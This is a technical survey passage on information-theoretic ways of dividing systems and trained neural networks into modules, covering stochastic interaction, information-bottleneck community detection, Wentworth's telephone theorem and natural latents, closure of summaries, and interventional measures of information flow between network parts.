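Now multiply and divide inside the logarithm by Π_B P(X′_B|X_B), the best predictions that anyone could make for each group from its own past. The risk splits into two parts:

r = I_π(X′|X) + Σ_B D( P(X′_B|X_B) ‖ Q(X′_B|X_B) ).

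The stochastic interaction is the error that comes from ignoring the links between groups, and no amount of data removes it. The sum is the error from not having learned each group's behaviour perfectly. When N is large, it is about d/2N for a model with d parameters, so

r ≈ I_π(X′|X) + d_π/2N.

In the four-node example, each group's model is a table in which each row gives the probability of every next state from one present state. The probabilities in a row add up to one, so a group of b nodes needs 2^b(2^b − 1) parameters. That is 2 for a single node, 12 for a pair and 240 for all four.

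| Partition | Bits lost by cutting | Parameters | Lowest risk when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2/3/4 | 2.31 | 8 | below 4 |
| 12/3/4 | 1.31 | 16 | 4 to 5 |
| 12/34 | 0.50 | 24 | 5 to 216 |
| 1234 | 0 | 240 | above 216 |

The other eleven partitions are never the best. Kolchinsky and Rocha place the three switches at N of about 3, 4 and 215. The first two are only illustrative, because the approximation is poor at such small N. The term d/2N is in natural-logarithm units, and converting it to bits would move the last switch to about 312 without changing the order.

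The intuitive division, 12/34, is therefore the best one over a wide range of N, without anyone having to pick a normalising factor. But with enough data, the undivided whole becomes the best choice again unless the parts are exactly independent, which the parts of a learned system practically never are. This matters more for artificial networks than for brains, because an analyst can run an artificial network as often as they like, while recordings from a brain are always short.

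Kolchinsky and Rocha accept that their modules depend on the modeller. They write that modularity is "normally treated as an objective property of a system's organization", whereas they consider it from the perspective of modelling and prediction. The modules also depend on the type of model, which they acknowledge as an important issue. If the model predicts each node separately from the present state of its group, it loses no accuracy on this network, and the undivided whole needs 64 parameters instead of 240. The whole then overtakes 12/34 at 48 observations instead of 216.

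They also defined total modularity, which doesn't depend on N. It is the sum, over all N, of how much better the best partition predicts than the undivided whole does. For two variables that copy each other with probability p and otherwise keep their own values, total modularity rises as p falls and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

According to a footnote in the paper, minimising risk is a form of information bottleneck. The observed transitions correspond to X, the model's fitted parameters to the summary T, and the system's true dynamics to Y. Good parameters contain little information about the particular observations and a lot about the dynamics. N corresponds to β. As N grows, nodes merge into groups one step at a time, much as new directions enter a Gaussian summary at critical values of β.

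But this bottleneck compresses the modeller's data, not the state of a subsystem. The 12/34 model drops node 2's vote altogether instead of passing on a summary of what nodes 3 and 4 need from the other pair. The criterion therefore finds boundaries that can be ignored with little loss of information, which is a stricter requirement than a short interface. If a subsystem sent out one unpredictable and important bit at every step, ignoring it would lose about 1 bit, whether the subsystem had two variables inside or two hundred.

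### Grouping nodes by where a random walk leads

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* (2005), Ziv, Middendorf and Wiggins applied the bottleneck directly to the nodes of a network. Their X is a node instead of a state, and the summary T is the group that the node belongs to. The relevance variable Y had to reflect how the network is connected, so they defined it using a random walk. A walker starts at node X and moves randomly along the connections for a fixed time, and Y is the node where it ends up. Two nodes belong in the same group if walks from them tend to end at the same nodes.

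One kind of walk they tried follows the same equation as the heat in Simon's building. They set the walk's duration to the slowest time scale of the diffusion, about 100 hours for the building with two rooms of two cubicles each. By then, a walker has a 0.68 probability of being in the room where it started, but its position gives almost no information about which of that room's two cubicles it started in. The starting cubicle gives 0.10 bits of information about the final one, and the starting room alone gives practically all of that. Groups made of one cubicle from each room would keep almost none of it.

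Ziv and colleagues used two algorithms. One starts with every node in its own group and repeatedly merges the pair of groups that keeps I(T;Y) highest. The other, which was usually more accurate, solves the three bottleneck equations while raising β step by step.

They also proposed a measure of how modular a whole network is. For every possible number of groups, they plotted the fraction of I(X;Y) that the groups keep against the fraction of H(X) that the groups use. The measure is the area under this curve, which lies between 0 and 1. If a network can't be summarised at all, the curve is the diagonal and the area is 0.5. In the two-room building, two groups use half of H(X) and keep nearly all of I(X;Y), so the area is about 0.75.

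Ziv and colleagues intended the measure for comparing networks of different sizes, but size affects it. Two well-mixed rooms with 50 cubicles each would score about 0.92, because naming the room takes 1 bit out of 6.6 instead of 1 out of 2. It is safer to compare a network with random ones of the same size, as they did for the gene regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*. That network, with 328 nodes, was more modular than is typical of 1,000 randomly rewired versions in which every node kept its number of connections.

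### How well it recovers planted modules

To test the method, Ziv and colleagues generated random networks of 128 nodes with four planted modules of 32 nodes each and an average of eight connections per node. They controlled the difficulty by varying the ratio of the probability of a connection between modules to the probability of a connection within a module. At a ratio of 0 the modules are separate, and at 1 they no longer exist.

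When set to find four groups, the bottleneck method assigned nodes accurately up to a ratio of about 1/3. Edge betweenness, an established method that repeatedly removes the connection lying on the largest number of shortest paths, was accurate only up to about 1/6. In a second test, with the ratio fixed at 0.3 and the number of groups unspecified, the bottleneck method found four groups in 82 of 100 networks, while edge betweenness found between 18 and 89 groups.

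The choice of four groups depended on both the bottleneck and a second measure. Splitting a group can never reduce I(T;Y), so maximising I(T;Y) alone would put every node in its own group. Ziv and colleagues ran the algorithm for every number of groups from 1 to 128 and picked the result with the highest Newman–Girvan modularity, Q, which is the fraction of connections that fall within groups minus the fraction expected if the connections were random. The 82 percent is therefore a result of using the bottleneck and Q together.

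It is still a good result, because a ratio of 0.3 is close to the limit of detection. *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks* (2011) showed that in very large, sparse networks, planted modules become undetectable beyond a certain level of noise. With four equal modules and eight connections per node, this threshold is a ratio of about 0.31. *Community detection in networks* (2016) notes that the change is gradual in networks of only 128 nodes.

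In another respect the test was easy, since the modules were equal in size and the nodes had similar numbers of connections. In *An information-theoretic framework for resolving community structure in complex networks*, Rosvall and Bergstrom compared Q with their own method, which looks for the shortest description of the network, on 128-node networks with denser connections. With four equal modules and moderate noise, both methods found the right number of modules every time. With one module of 96 nodes and one of 32, their method found two modules in every network at the lowest noise level and in 80 percent at the next. Q never found two, and found about five on average. A bottleneck method that relies on Q to choose the number of groups may well have the same weakness.

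Later comparisons used harder artificial networks, in which module sizes and numbers of connections vary widely. In *Community detection algorithms* (2009), the best methods were Infomap, one by Ronhovde and Nussinov, and one by Blondel and colleagues. *A Comparative Analysis of Community Detection Algorithms on Artificial Networks* (2016) reports that most algorithms do well on the 128-node test, which it describes as a poor proxy for real networks. Success on that test is therefore no longer a reason to prefer the bottleneck.

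*Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure* (2007) introduced Infomap, which also uses random walks. Infomap looks for the partition that allows the shortest description of a walk, with separate codes for steps within modules and steps between them. If the modules are too large, steps within them take many bits to describe, and if they are too small, the walker often crosses between them, which also lengthens the description. This criterion therefore determines both the modules and their number, without using Q.

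A random walker is still a poor model of what happens in a learned system. The version by Ziv and colleagues requires positive connection strengths and ignores the direction of connections, whereas neurons inhibit as well as excite, and their connections are mostly one-way. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems*, add that the same wiring can support very different dynamics. Stochastic interaction avoids this problem because it uses the system's own transitions, but it has other problems.

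### The answer depends on which states occur

Kolchinsky and Rocha compared two systems of two on/off variables. In system A, each variable copies the other's previous value. In system B, each variable flips its own previous value, regardless of the other. If all four starting states are equally likely, separating the variables loses 2 bits of information in A and none in B, which is the right result because the variables interact only in A.

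Suppose instead that the systems always start with one variable on and the other off. Both then alternate between the same two states, and each variable's next value follows from its own present value. Separating the variables now loses no predictive information in either system, even though every influence in A crosses the boundary. Kolchinsky and Rocha could tell the systems apart again only by letting the modeller intervene to set the starting states.

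The modules can also change as a system runs. Kolchinsky and colleagues simulated a ring of 100 chaotic units, each with equally strong links to its neighbours, so the wiring had no modules. When they disturbed single units and tracked the effects, they found blocks of neighbouring units that kept disturbances inside. The blocks took about 2,000 steps to form in one part of the ring and nearly 7,000 in the rest. When the coupling was stronger and the units were more chaotic, disturbances spread all the way round and no stable blocks appeared.

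A boundary that loses no information on one set of inputs may lose a lot on another, so a claim about the modules of a learned system is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the period for which it holds.

### Dependence that no pair of variables shows

A common shortcut is to measure the dependence between every pair of variables, draw a network of the strong links, and look for clusters in it. This fails for exclusive-or relations, like the earlier one between two fair coins and a record of whether they match. If we add an unrelated fourth variable to these three, every pair has zero mutual information, so the network has no links and the three related variables don't appear as a cluster.

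Multi-information does detect the relation, because the first three variables have 3 bits of entropy separately and only 2 together. Chan and colleagues' measure assigns these three 0.5 bits of shared information and puts them in a cluster without the fourth. But a search that builds groups by merging two at a time can still miss the relation, because joining any two of the three variables leaves the multi-information between groups at 1 bit. It falls to 0 only when all three are together.

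Chaos can hide modules from pairwise measures too. Kolchinsky and colleagues built a system of 80 chaotic units with three nested levels of modules in its wiring. The units showed no strong correlations over 10,000 steps, but small nudges to single units revealed all three levels, because the effects spread within the smallest modules before spreading between them.

### Too many partitions to check

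Even with a perfect measure, we would need a way to search the possible partitions, and ten variables already have 115,975 of them. If we consider only partitions into two groups, N variables have 2^(N−1) − 1. That is 511 for ten variables, but the number roughly doubles with each variable added.

For two groups, however, the best split can be found exactly without checking every possibility. The mutual information between a group and everything outside it is submodular, meaning that adding a variable to a small group raises this information by at least as much as adding the same variable to a larger group that contains the small one. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) used this property to find the split with the least mutual information between the two groups. It used Queyranne's algorithm, which needs a number of evaluations proportional to N³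 for N variables.

Stochastic interaction is not submodular, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Kitazono and colleagues still tested the algorithm on it. In every trial, the algorithm found the same cut as an exhaustive search, both for simulated networks of 14 variables and for sets of 14 electrodes on a monkey's brain. Extrapolating from their timings, they estimated that 100 variables would take about 197 seconds, compared with 10²⁵ seconds for an exhaustive search.

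These results cover only unnormalised cuts into two groups. For N variables and K groups, the number of evaluations grows as N^(3(K−1)). With 100 variables, going from two groups to three raises it from the order of a million to the order of a trillion. Normalising the objective is one way to avoid lopsided cuts, but it can destroy submodularity even for mutual information.

A boundary can be far from the correct one even when the information measure is close to its minimum. Kitazono and colleagues also tested a measure that counts only influences from one time step to the next. In 3 percent of networks that had two unconnected halves, the algorithm split off a single variable instead of separating the halves, and the measure's value for that split was close to the minimum.

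Each evaluation also requires the entropies of large groups of variables, which are impractical to estimate in general. Kitazono and colleagues therefore treated all their data as jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution depends only on the averages of its variables and on how each pair varies together, so this approximation makes the search feasible but again hides exclusive-or relations.

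## When can a summary stand in for the inside of a subsystem altogether?

A summary that is sufficient for one observer of a subsystem may be nearly useless to another. In the earlier example with three fair bits, the majority takes 1 bit to record and keeps all the information the bits contain about Y. Suppose another part of the system depends on the parity of the bits, whether the number of ones is odd or even. The majority provides only 0.19 bits of information about parity. The number of ones is sufficient for both observers but takes 1.81 bits to record. If two more observers read the first and second bits directly, no summary shorter than the full state is sufficient for all four.

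An analyst rarely knows every observer of a brain region or part of a network. A short summary can serve all of them only if something limits what they respond to, and distance may be one such limit.

### Only what is copied exactly travels far

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth believes most abstractions people use are summaries of the information that is relevant far away. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) sets out the mathematics behind this idea, using the game in which each player whispers a message to the next.

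Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ what the nth player hears. Each player hears only the previous one, and processing can't add information, so I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises from one player to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so the loss at each step must shrink towards zero. In the long run, any information about M₀ is either lost or passed on almost perfectly. If each player misreports a coin toss one time in ten, the first listener has 0.53 bits of information about it, the tenth has 0.008 and the twentieth has less than 0.0001. But if every player preserves the length of the message exactly, even the last one knows how long the original was.

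Perfect transmission has a specific form. If Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain exactly the same information about M₀, there are two functions for which

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with probability 1, and their shared value carries all of that information. To see why, let fₙ(m) be the probabilities for M₀ that somebody who hears m should hold. Hearing Mₙ₊₁ adds nothing for a person who already knows Mₙ, and if no information was lost, the reverse is also true. A person who knows both must therefore reach the same probabilities from either one. The function fₙ groups messages by what they imply about M₀, which makes it the minimal sufficient statistic of Mₙ for M₀.

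In a physical system, the messages become layers of variables. Each layer must be a Markov blanket, which means that, given its state, everything on one side is independent of everything on the other. In Wentworth's example, somebody measures a toaster's temperature from across the room, and the layers are nested shells of air around the toaster. The layers can also be successive moments. In a closed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the details of the molecules' motion, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, so only those three numbers are useful for long-range prediction.

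The match between layers needs to be exact only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, throws the third away, and repeats this with every new piece. Each cut adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. Along any single line of descent, the lengths tend to drift further from the original. But the average length of all the pieces in a round changes less with each round, and its error relative to the original always has a standard deviation below 1 millimetre.

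### Asking again

Asking for a misheard message again can recover information that the first hearing lost, which seems to contradict the claim that lost information stays lost. Suppose a listener hears one report of the coin toss and then asks the witness to repeat it, with an independent one-in-ten chance of error each time. One report gives 0.53 bits about the toss, and the two together give 0.74.

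The information can rise because the first report was not a complete layer. The witness still remembered the toss, and that memory reached the listener by a route that bypassed the first report. A complete layer would include the witness's memory, which held the full bit all along. If the witness forgets and no other trace remains, asking again doesn't help. Similarly, when one person loses an insight and another rediscovers it, whatever led to it was still in the world. The objection therefore refutes only the assumption that each message is a layer by itself, not the theorem.

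The theorem is harder to apply to a system with memory or feedback, because each layer has to include everything that later processing might use. Signals in a brain run in loops, so such a layer might include most of the brain, and the brain then couldn't be divided into a long series of layers.

A reviewer of *The Telephone Theorem* raised a different problem. The theorem keeps M₀ fixed and summarises the distant layers, but someone predicting many distant things from M₀ needs a summary of M₀ itself. In the string example, the later pieces give only a blurred estimate of the original length, but the shortest lossless summary of the original for predicting them is still its exact length. The reviewer also found the result close to tautological, because keeping the probabilities for M₀ is always enough, and a quantity that only falls and can't go below zero has to level off. That criticism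 seems fair. The hard part is finding the conserved quantities of a particular system, and the theorem gives no general method for that.

It also doesn't specify how far is far enough. If the error rate is one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the listener after ten steps still has 0.92 bits, and the information drops to about 0.01 bits only after a thousand steps.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

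Wentworth's later work drops the long chain and considers just two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent is a variable that somebody's model uses to explain the observations without being one of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

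Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Either state alone is enough to work out the temperature very precisely. Once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one region give practically no further information about those in the other.

Now let X₁ be a subsystem and X₂ the rest of the system. Mediation makes Λ a sufficient summary of X₁ for predicting X₂, as in the lossless version of the information bottleneck. Redundancy also requires X₂ to contain the whole summary. Together, these conditions imply that H(Λ) = I(X₁;X₂), so all the information in the summary is about the rest of the system. The majority of the three bits fails this test because its entropy is 1 bit, but only 0.531 bits of that is information about X₂.

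Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent, because one exists only if X₁ and X₂ become independent given some quantity that each determines on its own. A coin toss and an unreliable report of it share 0.53 bits, but only a constant can be determined from each one alone. Choosing the toss as Λ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ for someone who has only the report, while choosing a constant leaves all 0.53 bits of dependence unexplained.

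### Translation between observers

Natural latents can serve different observers because of a theorem: if Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ′. If someone who knew Λ were still unsure about Λ′, looking at X₁ would therefore tell them something new about X₂, which mediation rules out.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant. Any two natural latents over the same parts are relabellings of each other.

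Wentworth and Lorell imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. For example, even if Bob tracked every molecule in one region of the gas, the temperature Alice uses as her latent would still follow from his records.

No weaker condition guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or he could likewise use X₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. So a natural latent serves every observer, provided they agree on the probabilities and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂.

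### When the conditions hold only roughly

Let ε_med be the mediation error and ε_red the largest uncertainty about the redundant variable Λ′ that remains after seeing one part, both in bits. With two parts, knowing the mediator leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always shows which side led in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, mostly because the coin might be almost fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which side led in the first batch.

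*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, describes how the guarantee can fail if the two observers' probabilities differ slightly. Defining the latents by a single true distribution that both observers approximate might fix this, though neither can observe that distribution directly.

*$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) describes a weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy, in which each part must give as much information about Λ as both parts together but need not determine Λ. A Λ made up of a gas's temperature and an unrelated coin toss qualifies, although no measurement of the gas reveals the toss. Wentworth and Lorell explained when they announced *Natural Latents* that they had switched to the deterministic form because the stochastic one gave much less satisfying guarantees. They hoped to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists over two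 variables, an approximate deterministic one does too.

They announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It relied on the claim in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that replacing Λ with a fresh value drawn from its probabilities given X₂ alone increases the redundancy error by at most a factor of nine. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case where the factor exceeded ten, and Wentworth and Lorell then built cases where it grows without limit. The faulty step scaled down the probabilities until the differences between them were tiny, then treated their ratios as close to 1, even though scaling two numbers by the same factor doesn't change their ratio.

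In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) repaired the resampling result by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is the information that a single sample gives about which of two distributions it came from. Under this measure, each new error is at most five times the sum of the old ones. Lorell left open whether it is the right measure, since the Kullback–Leibler divergence has a clearer meaning as a number of extra bits.

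About a year after the first attempt, a new proof of the original conjecture succeeded, and a computer check confirmed it. Its method works only for two variables. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because it uses deterministic redundancy.

### Summaries that run by themselves

A natural latent describes what two parts share, but a summary that replaces one of them must also update itself without the details it leaves out. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a computer program. When a program executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the electrons in the transistors. Physicists rely on a similar independence between levels of description. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) argues that a level is well defined if it has closure.

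Let X be the detailed state of a system and Z a summary of it, both changing over time. Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure.

Z has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the full past of X does:

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0.

Two possible histories of X belong to the same group if they give the same predictions about Z's future, and histories of Z are grouped in the same way. Z has causal closure if the two sets of groups correspond one to one, so that every detail of X's history that makes a difference to Z's future can be recovered from Z's history.

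Computational closure compares Z's groups with a finer grouping of X's histories, based on what those histories predict about X's own future. The finer groups are the causal states that Shalizi and Crutchfield related to the bottleneck. These states and the rules for moving between them form the simplest machine that reproduces the process. Z has computational closure if merging states of X's machine yields Z's machine.

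Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If Z depends only on the present state of X, either one implies computational closure. The reverse is false, as one of their counterexamples shows. In it, a system X has four states. From states 1 and 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Let Z be A in states 1 and 2, and B in states 3 and 4. If all four starting states are equally likely, the sequence of As and Bs looks like tosses of a fair coin. The simplest machine for a fair coin has a single state, and merging all the states of any machine produces it, so Z has computational closure. But the present state of X determines the next letter, while Z's own past doesn't help predict it. Computational closure alone is therefore too weak a test of whether a subsystem can be treated as a black box.

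### A gas in two chambers

In the Ehrenfest model, n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays put. The full state X lists the chamber of every molecule, and the summary Z is the number in the first chamber. If Z is z, it falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and stays the same with probability 1 − q.

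With 40 molecules and q = ½, the full state has about a trillion possible values and the summary has 41. If 30 molecules are in the first chamber, the count falls with probability 0.375 and rises with probability 0.125, whichever 30 they are. The count therefore has all three kinds of closure. It can be simulated exactly without simulating any molecules. Setting the count, and leaving to chance which molecules are in which chamber, controls the count's future as well as any intervention on individual molecules could.

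The test applied here is strong lumpability, which requires every detailed state with the same summary to give the same probabilities for the next summary. If a system passes, the summary works from any starting distribution. The A-and-B system fails, and its letters look like coin tosses only for suitable starting distributions.

However, a small change can break exact closure. If one of the 40 molecules were stuck to a wall, the probability of the count falling from 30 would be 0.3625 or 0.375, depending on which chamber the molecule was stuck in. The count would still be an excellent summary, but it would no longer be exactly closed.

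Rosas and colleagues also found closure in a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between neurons. Each neuron's chance of switching on depends only on how well the current activity matches each stored pattern. The match scores, one per pattern, therefore evolve without reference to individual neurons. But the researchers knew the network's equations and stored patterns. For large systems known only from data, they say estimating the machines is the main obstacle.

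### Replacing one part of a larger system

The gas has no outside, whereas a subsystem in a brain or a network has inputs and outputs. To apply closure there, take a summary of the whole system that keeps the outside, Y, in full and replaces the inside, X, with T. If the present state of the whole system determines the probabilities of the next one, the condition is

I(Xₜ; Tₜ₊₁, Yₜ₊₁ | Tₜ, Yₜ) = 0.

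A summary can stand in for the inside of a subsystem altogether if, given the summary and the current state of the outside, the remaining details of the inside don't help predict either the next state of the outside or the next value of the summary. The information bottleneck, with the next state of the outside as its target, covers only the prediction of the outside.

The four-node network from Kolchinsky and Rocha shows that a summary can capture a subsystem's immediate effect on other nodes without predicting the summary's own next state. The subsystem is nodes 1 and 2. Node 1 switches on if either was on, and node 2 switches on if both were. Only node 2 affects the other pair, so its state is enough to determine the subsystem's effect on their next step. But an analyst who keeps only node 2 can't tell whether it will stay on, because that also depends on node 1.

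| Nodes 1 and 2 | What node 2 will do |
|---|---|
| Both off, or only node 1 on | Stay off |
| Only node 2 on | Switch off at the next step and stay off |
| Both on | Stay on |

A summary with these three values updates itself and supplies everything the other pair will ever need from the subsystem, so it can replace the inside completely. The two-valued summary can replace the inside for only one step.

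The condition still depends on how the analyst obtained the probabilities. Rosas and colleagues note that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if X includes everything relevant. If some causes are hidden, causal closure is only a best guess from the available data.

### What counts as far away, and which variables to start from

| Approach | What it requires | What it tolerates | What the user chooses |
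|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | A series of layers, each separating its two sides | Losses early in the series | The layers, and how many count as far |
| Natural latents | A variable that explains all dependence between the parts and can be read from each | Small errors, with known bounds | The parts |
| Informational closure | A summary that predicts itself as well as the full state does | Nothing, in the exact theorems | The starting variables and the level of detail |

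The approaches can give different answers for the same variable. Rosas and colleagues discuss a ring of on/off cells in which each cell's next state is the parity of itself and its two neighbours. Every cell contributes to three parities, so the parity of the whole ring never changes. The parity therefore has informational closure, and it persists through every layer if the layers are successive moments. But if all states of the ring are equally likely, one half of the ring gives no information about the parity of the whole, so parity is not a natural latent over the two halves.

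Closure has trivial solutions, as the search for partitions did with the undivided whole. The full state is always closed, and so is a constant. A stream of pure noise is closed too, because nothing predicts its future. Rosas and colleagues handle noise by comparing machines instead of summaries, since noise and a constant both reduce to a machine with one state. That still leaves a hierarchy of closed levels, and the user has to choose which to work with.

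The difficulty with natural latents is choosing the parts. If X₁ and X₂ are single rolls of a die with an unknown bias, each reveals little about the bias. If they are instead batches of 500 rolls of the same die, each gives a good estimate. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way because it usually gives much better error bounds. In a trained network, the parts could be neurons, layers or subspaces, and a variable that can be estimated from either part under one division may be impossible to estimate from either part under another.

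## Is shared information the right thing to measure inside a trained network?

A trained network is far easier to experiment on than a brain, because an analyst can run it on any input, record every neuron's activation (the number it outputs), and overwrite any activation to see what changes. Placing module boundaries where the mutual information between parts of the network is low is an obvious approach, but it has two problems. Two parts can share information without either affecting the other, and in many networks the mutual information between layers is infinite regardless of what the network has learned.

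### Ducks and shadows

In a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI alignment researchers, a group trying to define modularity described an imaginary network with two completely separate modules, one that counts the ducks in a picture and one that counts the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the training pictures, the two counts tend to rise and fall together, so the modules share a lot of information. An analyst who divides the network only where mutual information is low would treat them as one module. This will happen often, because all the parts of a network ultimately depend on the same input.

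The natural correction, conditioning on the input A, removes too much. It measures I(B;C|A), the information that two parts B and C still share once A is known. In a network without randomness, A determines both B and C, so this conditional information is always zero, even if C gets everything it uses from B. In one of the group's examples, A is the number 345,789, B divides it by three, and C adds B's result to A. C depends on B, but I(B;C|A) is zero because anyone who knows A could do the division themselves. Information theory doesn't account for the computation needed to get from A to B.

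### Setting B by force

The group's solution was to intervene. An analyst first runs the network over the training data and records how often B takes each value. In a second run, the analyst replaces B's value on each input with one drawn from those frequencies, regardless of what the input is, and records C. The proposed measure is

Σ_b P(b) Σ_c P(c|do(B=b)) log₂ [ P(c|do(B=b)) / P(c) ].

B keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection to A. The group was least certain about this choice of distribution.

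This is almost the same as the information flow that Ay and Polani had already defined in a 2008 paper. They divide by the average of P(c|do(B=b)) over all values of B, whereas the denominator in the group's formula, P(c), seems to mean C's ordinary frequencies. On that reading, the group's version divides by zero and becomes infinite if an intervention makes C take a value that it never takes in normal running. Ay and Polani's version can never exceed the entropy of B. The group probably intended that version, since they described their formula as ordinary mutual information with an intervention in it, and the examples below use Ay and Polani's version.

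### Three small circuits

Let A be a fair bit that B copies. C can then depend on A and B in three ways.

| Circuit | Information B and C share | Flow when B is set | Flow when A is held fixed and B is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| C copies A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| C copies B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| C is A exclusive-or B | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The top row has the same structure as the ducks and shadows example. B and C always agree, but forcing B to a new value does not change C, so the flow from B to C is zero. Mutual information is the same for this circuit and the one below it, where C does get its value from B.

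In the last circuit, as in Ay and Polani's four-variable example, C is always 0 when the circuit runs normally, so it shares no information with any other variable. If an experimenter sets B but leaves A alone, A is still a fair coin, so C is 1 half the time whatever the value of B, and the plain flow is also zero. But if the experimenter also holds A fixed, C equals B when A is 0 and the opposite of B when A is 1. B then determines C completely, and the flow is 1 bit.

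Ay and Polani also defined a flow for cases where the experimenter holds other variables fixed, but it doesn't give this 1 bit. The experimenter sets A, and B then takes the values it would normally take for that A. Because B copies A, fixing A also fixes B, so the flow from B to C is zero in all three circuits. If B copied A with an error rate of one in ten, the same measure would give 0.47 bits for the second and third circuits, so B would appear to have more influence despite being a worse copy.

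Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, proposed a measure without this problem. They imagine cutting the wire from B to C and feeding the loose end with random draws from B's usual values. The strength of the wire is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities in the intact system and those in the cut one. When C's only inputs are A and B, this is

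Σ P(a,b) P(c|a,b) log₂ [ P(c|a,b) / Σ_b′ P(b′) P(c|a,b′) ],

summed over a, b and c. It gives 0, 1 and 1 bit for the three circuits, and errors in B's copying don't change the result for the last one. The LessWrong group had chosen the same distribution for B, so their doubts about it were probably misplaced. The trouble with their formula is that it averages over A before comparing the effects of different values of B, which lets opposite effects cancel.

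The better measure takes more work because the analyst has to see how C responds to many values of B on each input. With 60,000 training images and as many recorded values of B, there are 3.6 billion combinations, although a random sample of them may be enough.

### From one wire to a boundary

The LessWrong group suggested turning their measure into a modularity score by splitting the network into two parts in every possible way and measuring how much information the parts exchange under intervention. The split with the least exchange gives the modules. The score is the average exchange over all splits divided by the exchange in that split. A score of 10 would mean that the modules exchange a tenth as much information as the two parts of a split do on average.

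The group knew that nobody could check every division of a real network, so they suggested estimating the average from a random sample and searching for the minimum with a genetic algorithm, guided most of the time by a quantity that is easier to compute. They also knew that very small parts exchange little information simply because they are small. The score would need a weighting to correct for this, but they didn't know which one. The same problem led earlier researchers to their ad hoc normalising factors. The score is also undefined if two halves of a network are entirely separate, because it is a ratio and the minimum it divides by is then zero.

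They had no proof that their formula was the right one. It came from intuition and gave sensible answers for a coin-toss example, but they had not yet tried it on a network. They were also unsure how to apply it when B and C each span several layers and influence each other, how many modules to look for, and whether modules should consist of neurons or subspaces.

Janzing and colleagues also found that adding up the strengths of the wires that cross a boundary can give the wrong total. Suppose a sender transmits one bit over three wires, and the receiver takes the majority value. Cutting any one wire has no effect, so each has a strength of zero, but cutting all three destroys 1 bit. In the exclusive-or circuit, the sum is too high, because the wires from A and B to C each have a strength of 1 bit, but the two together also have a strength of only 1 bit. An analyst therefore has to cut all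 the wires across a boundary at once. Even then, the result may exceed the number of bits in the sender's state. If a single bit goes out to ten receivers that copy it, the ten wires together have a strength of 10 bits.

### Infinite information, or information that never changes

The LessWrong group planned to sort each activation into one of about ten bins before counting how often each value occurs. Some step like this is unavoidable, because the information shared between exact values can be infinite. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1, and a neuron outputs T = 0.001X. Multiplying the exact value of T by 1,000 recovers every decimal place of X. Each decimal place carries 3.3 bits and there are infinitely many of them, so I(X;T) is infinite. The same is true for T = 5X or any other nonzero weight.

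Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the same thing happens in whole networks. A neuron's activation function is the rule that turns its total input into its output. If this function is smooth and always increasing, and the network's input varies continuously, the information between the input and a later layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights. The theorem covers the sigmoid and tanh, two common functions that squash any number into a limited range. It holds even if the later layers have fewer neurons.

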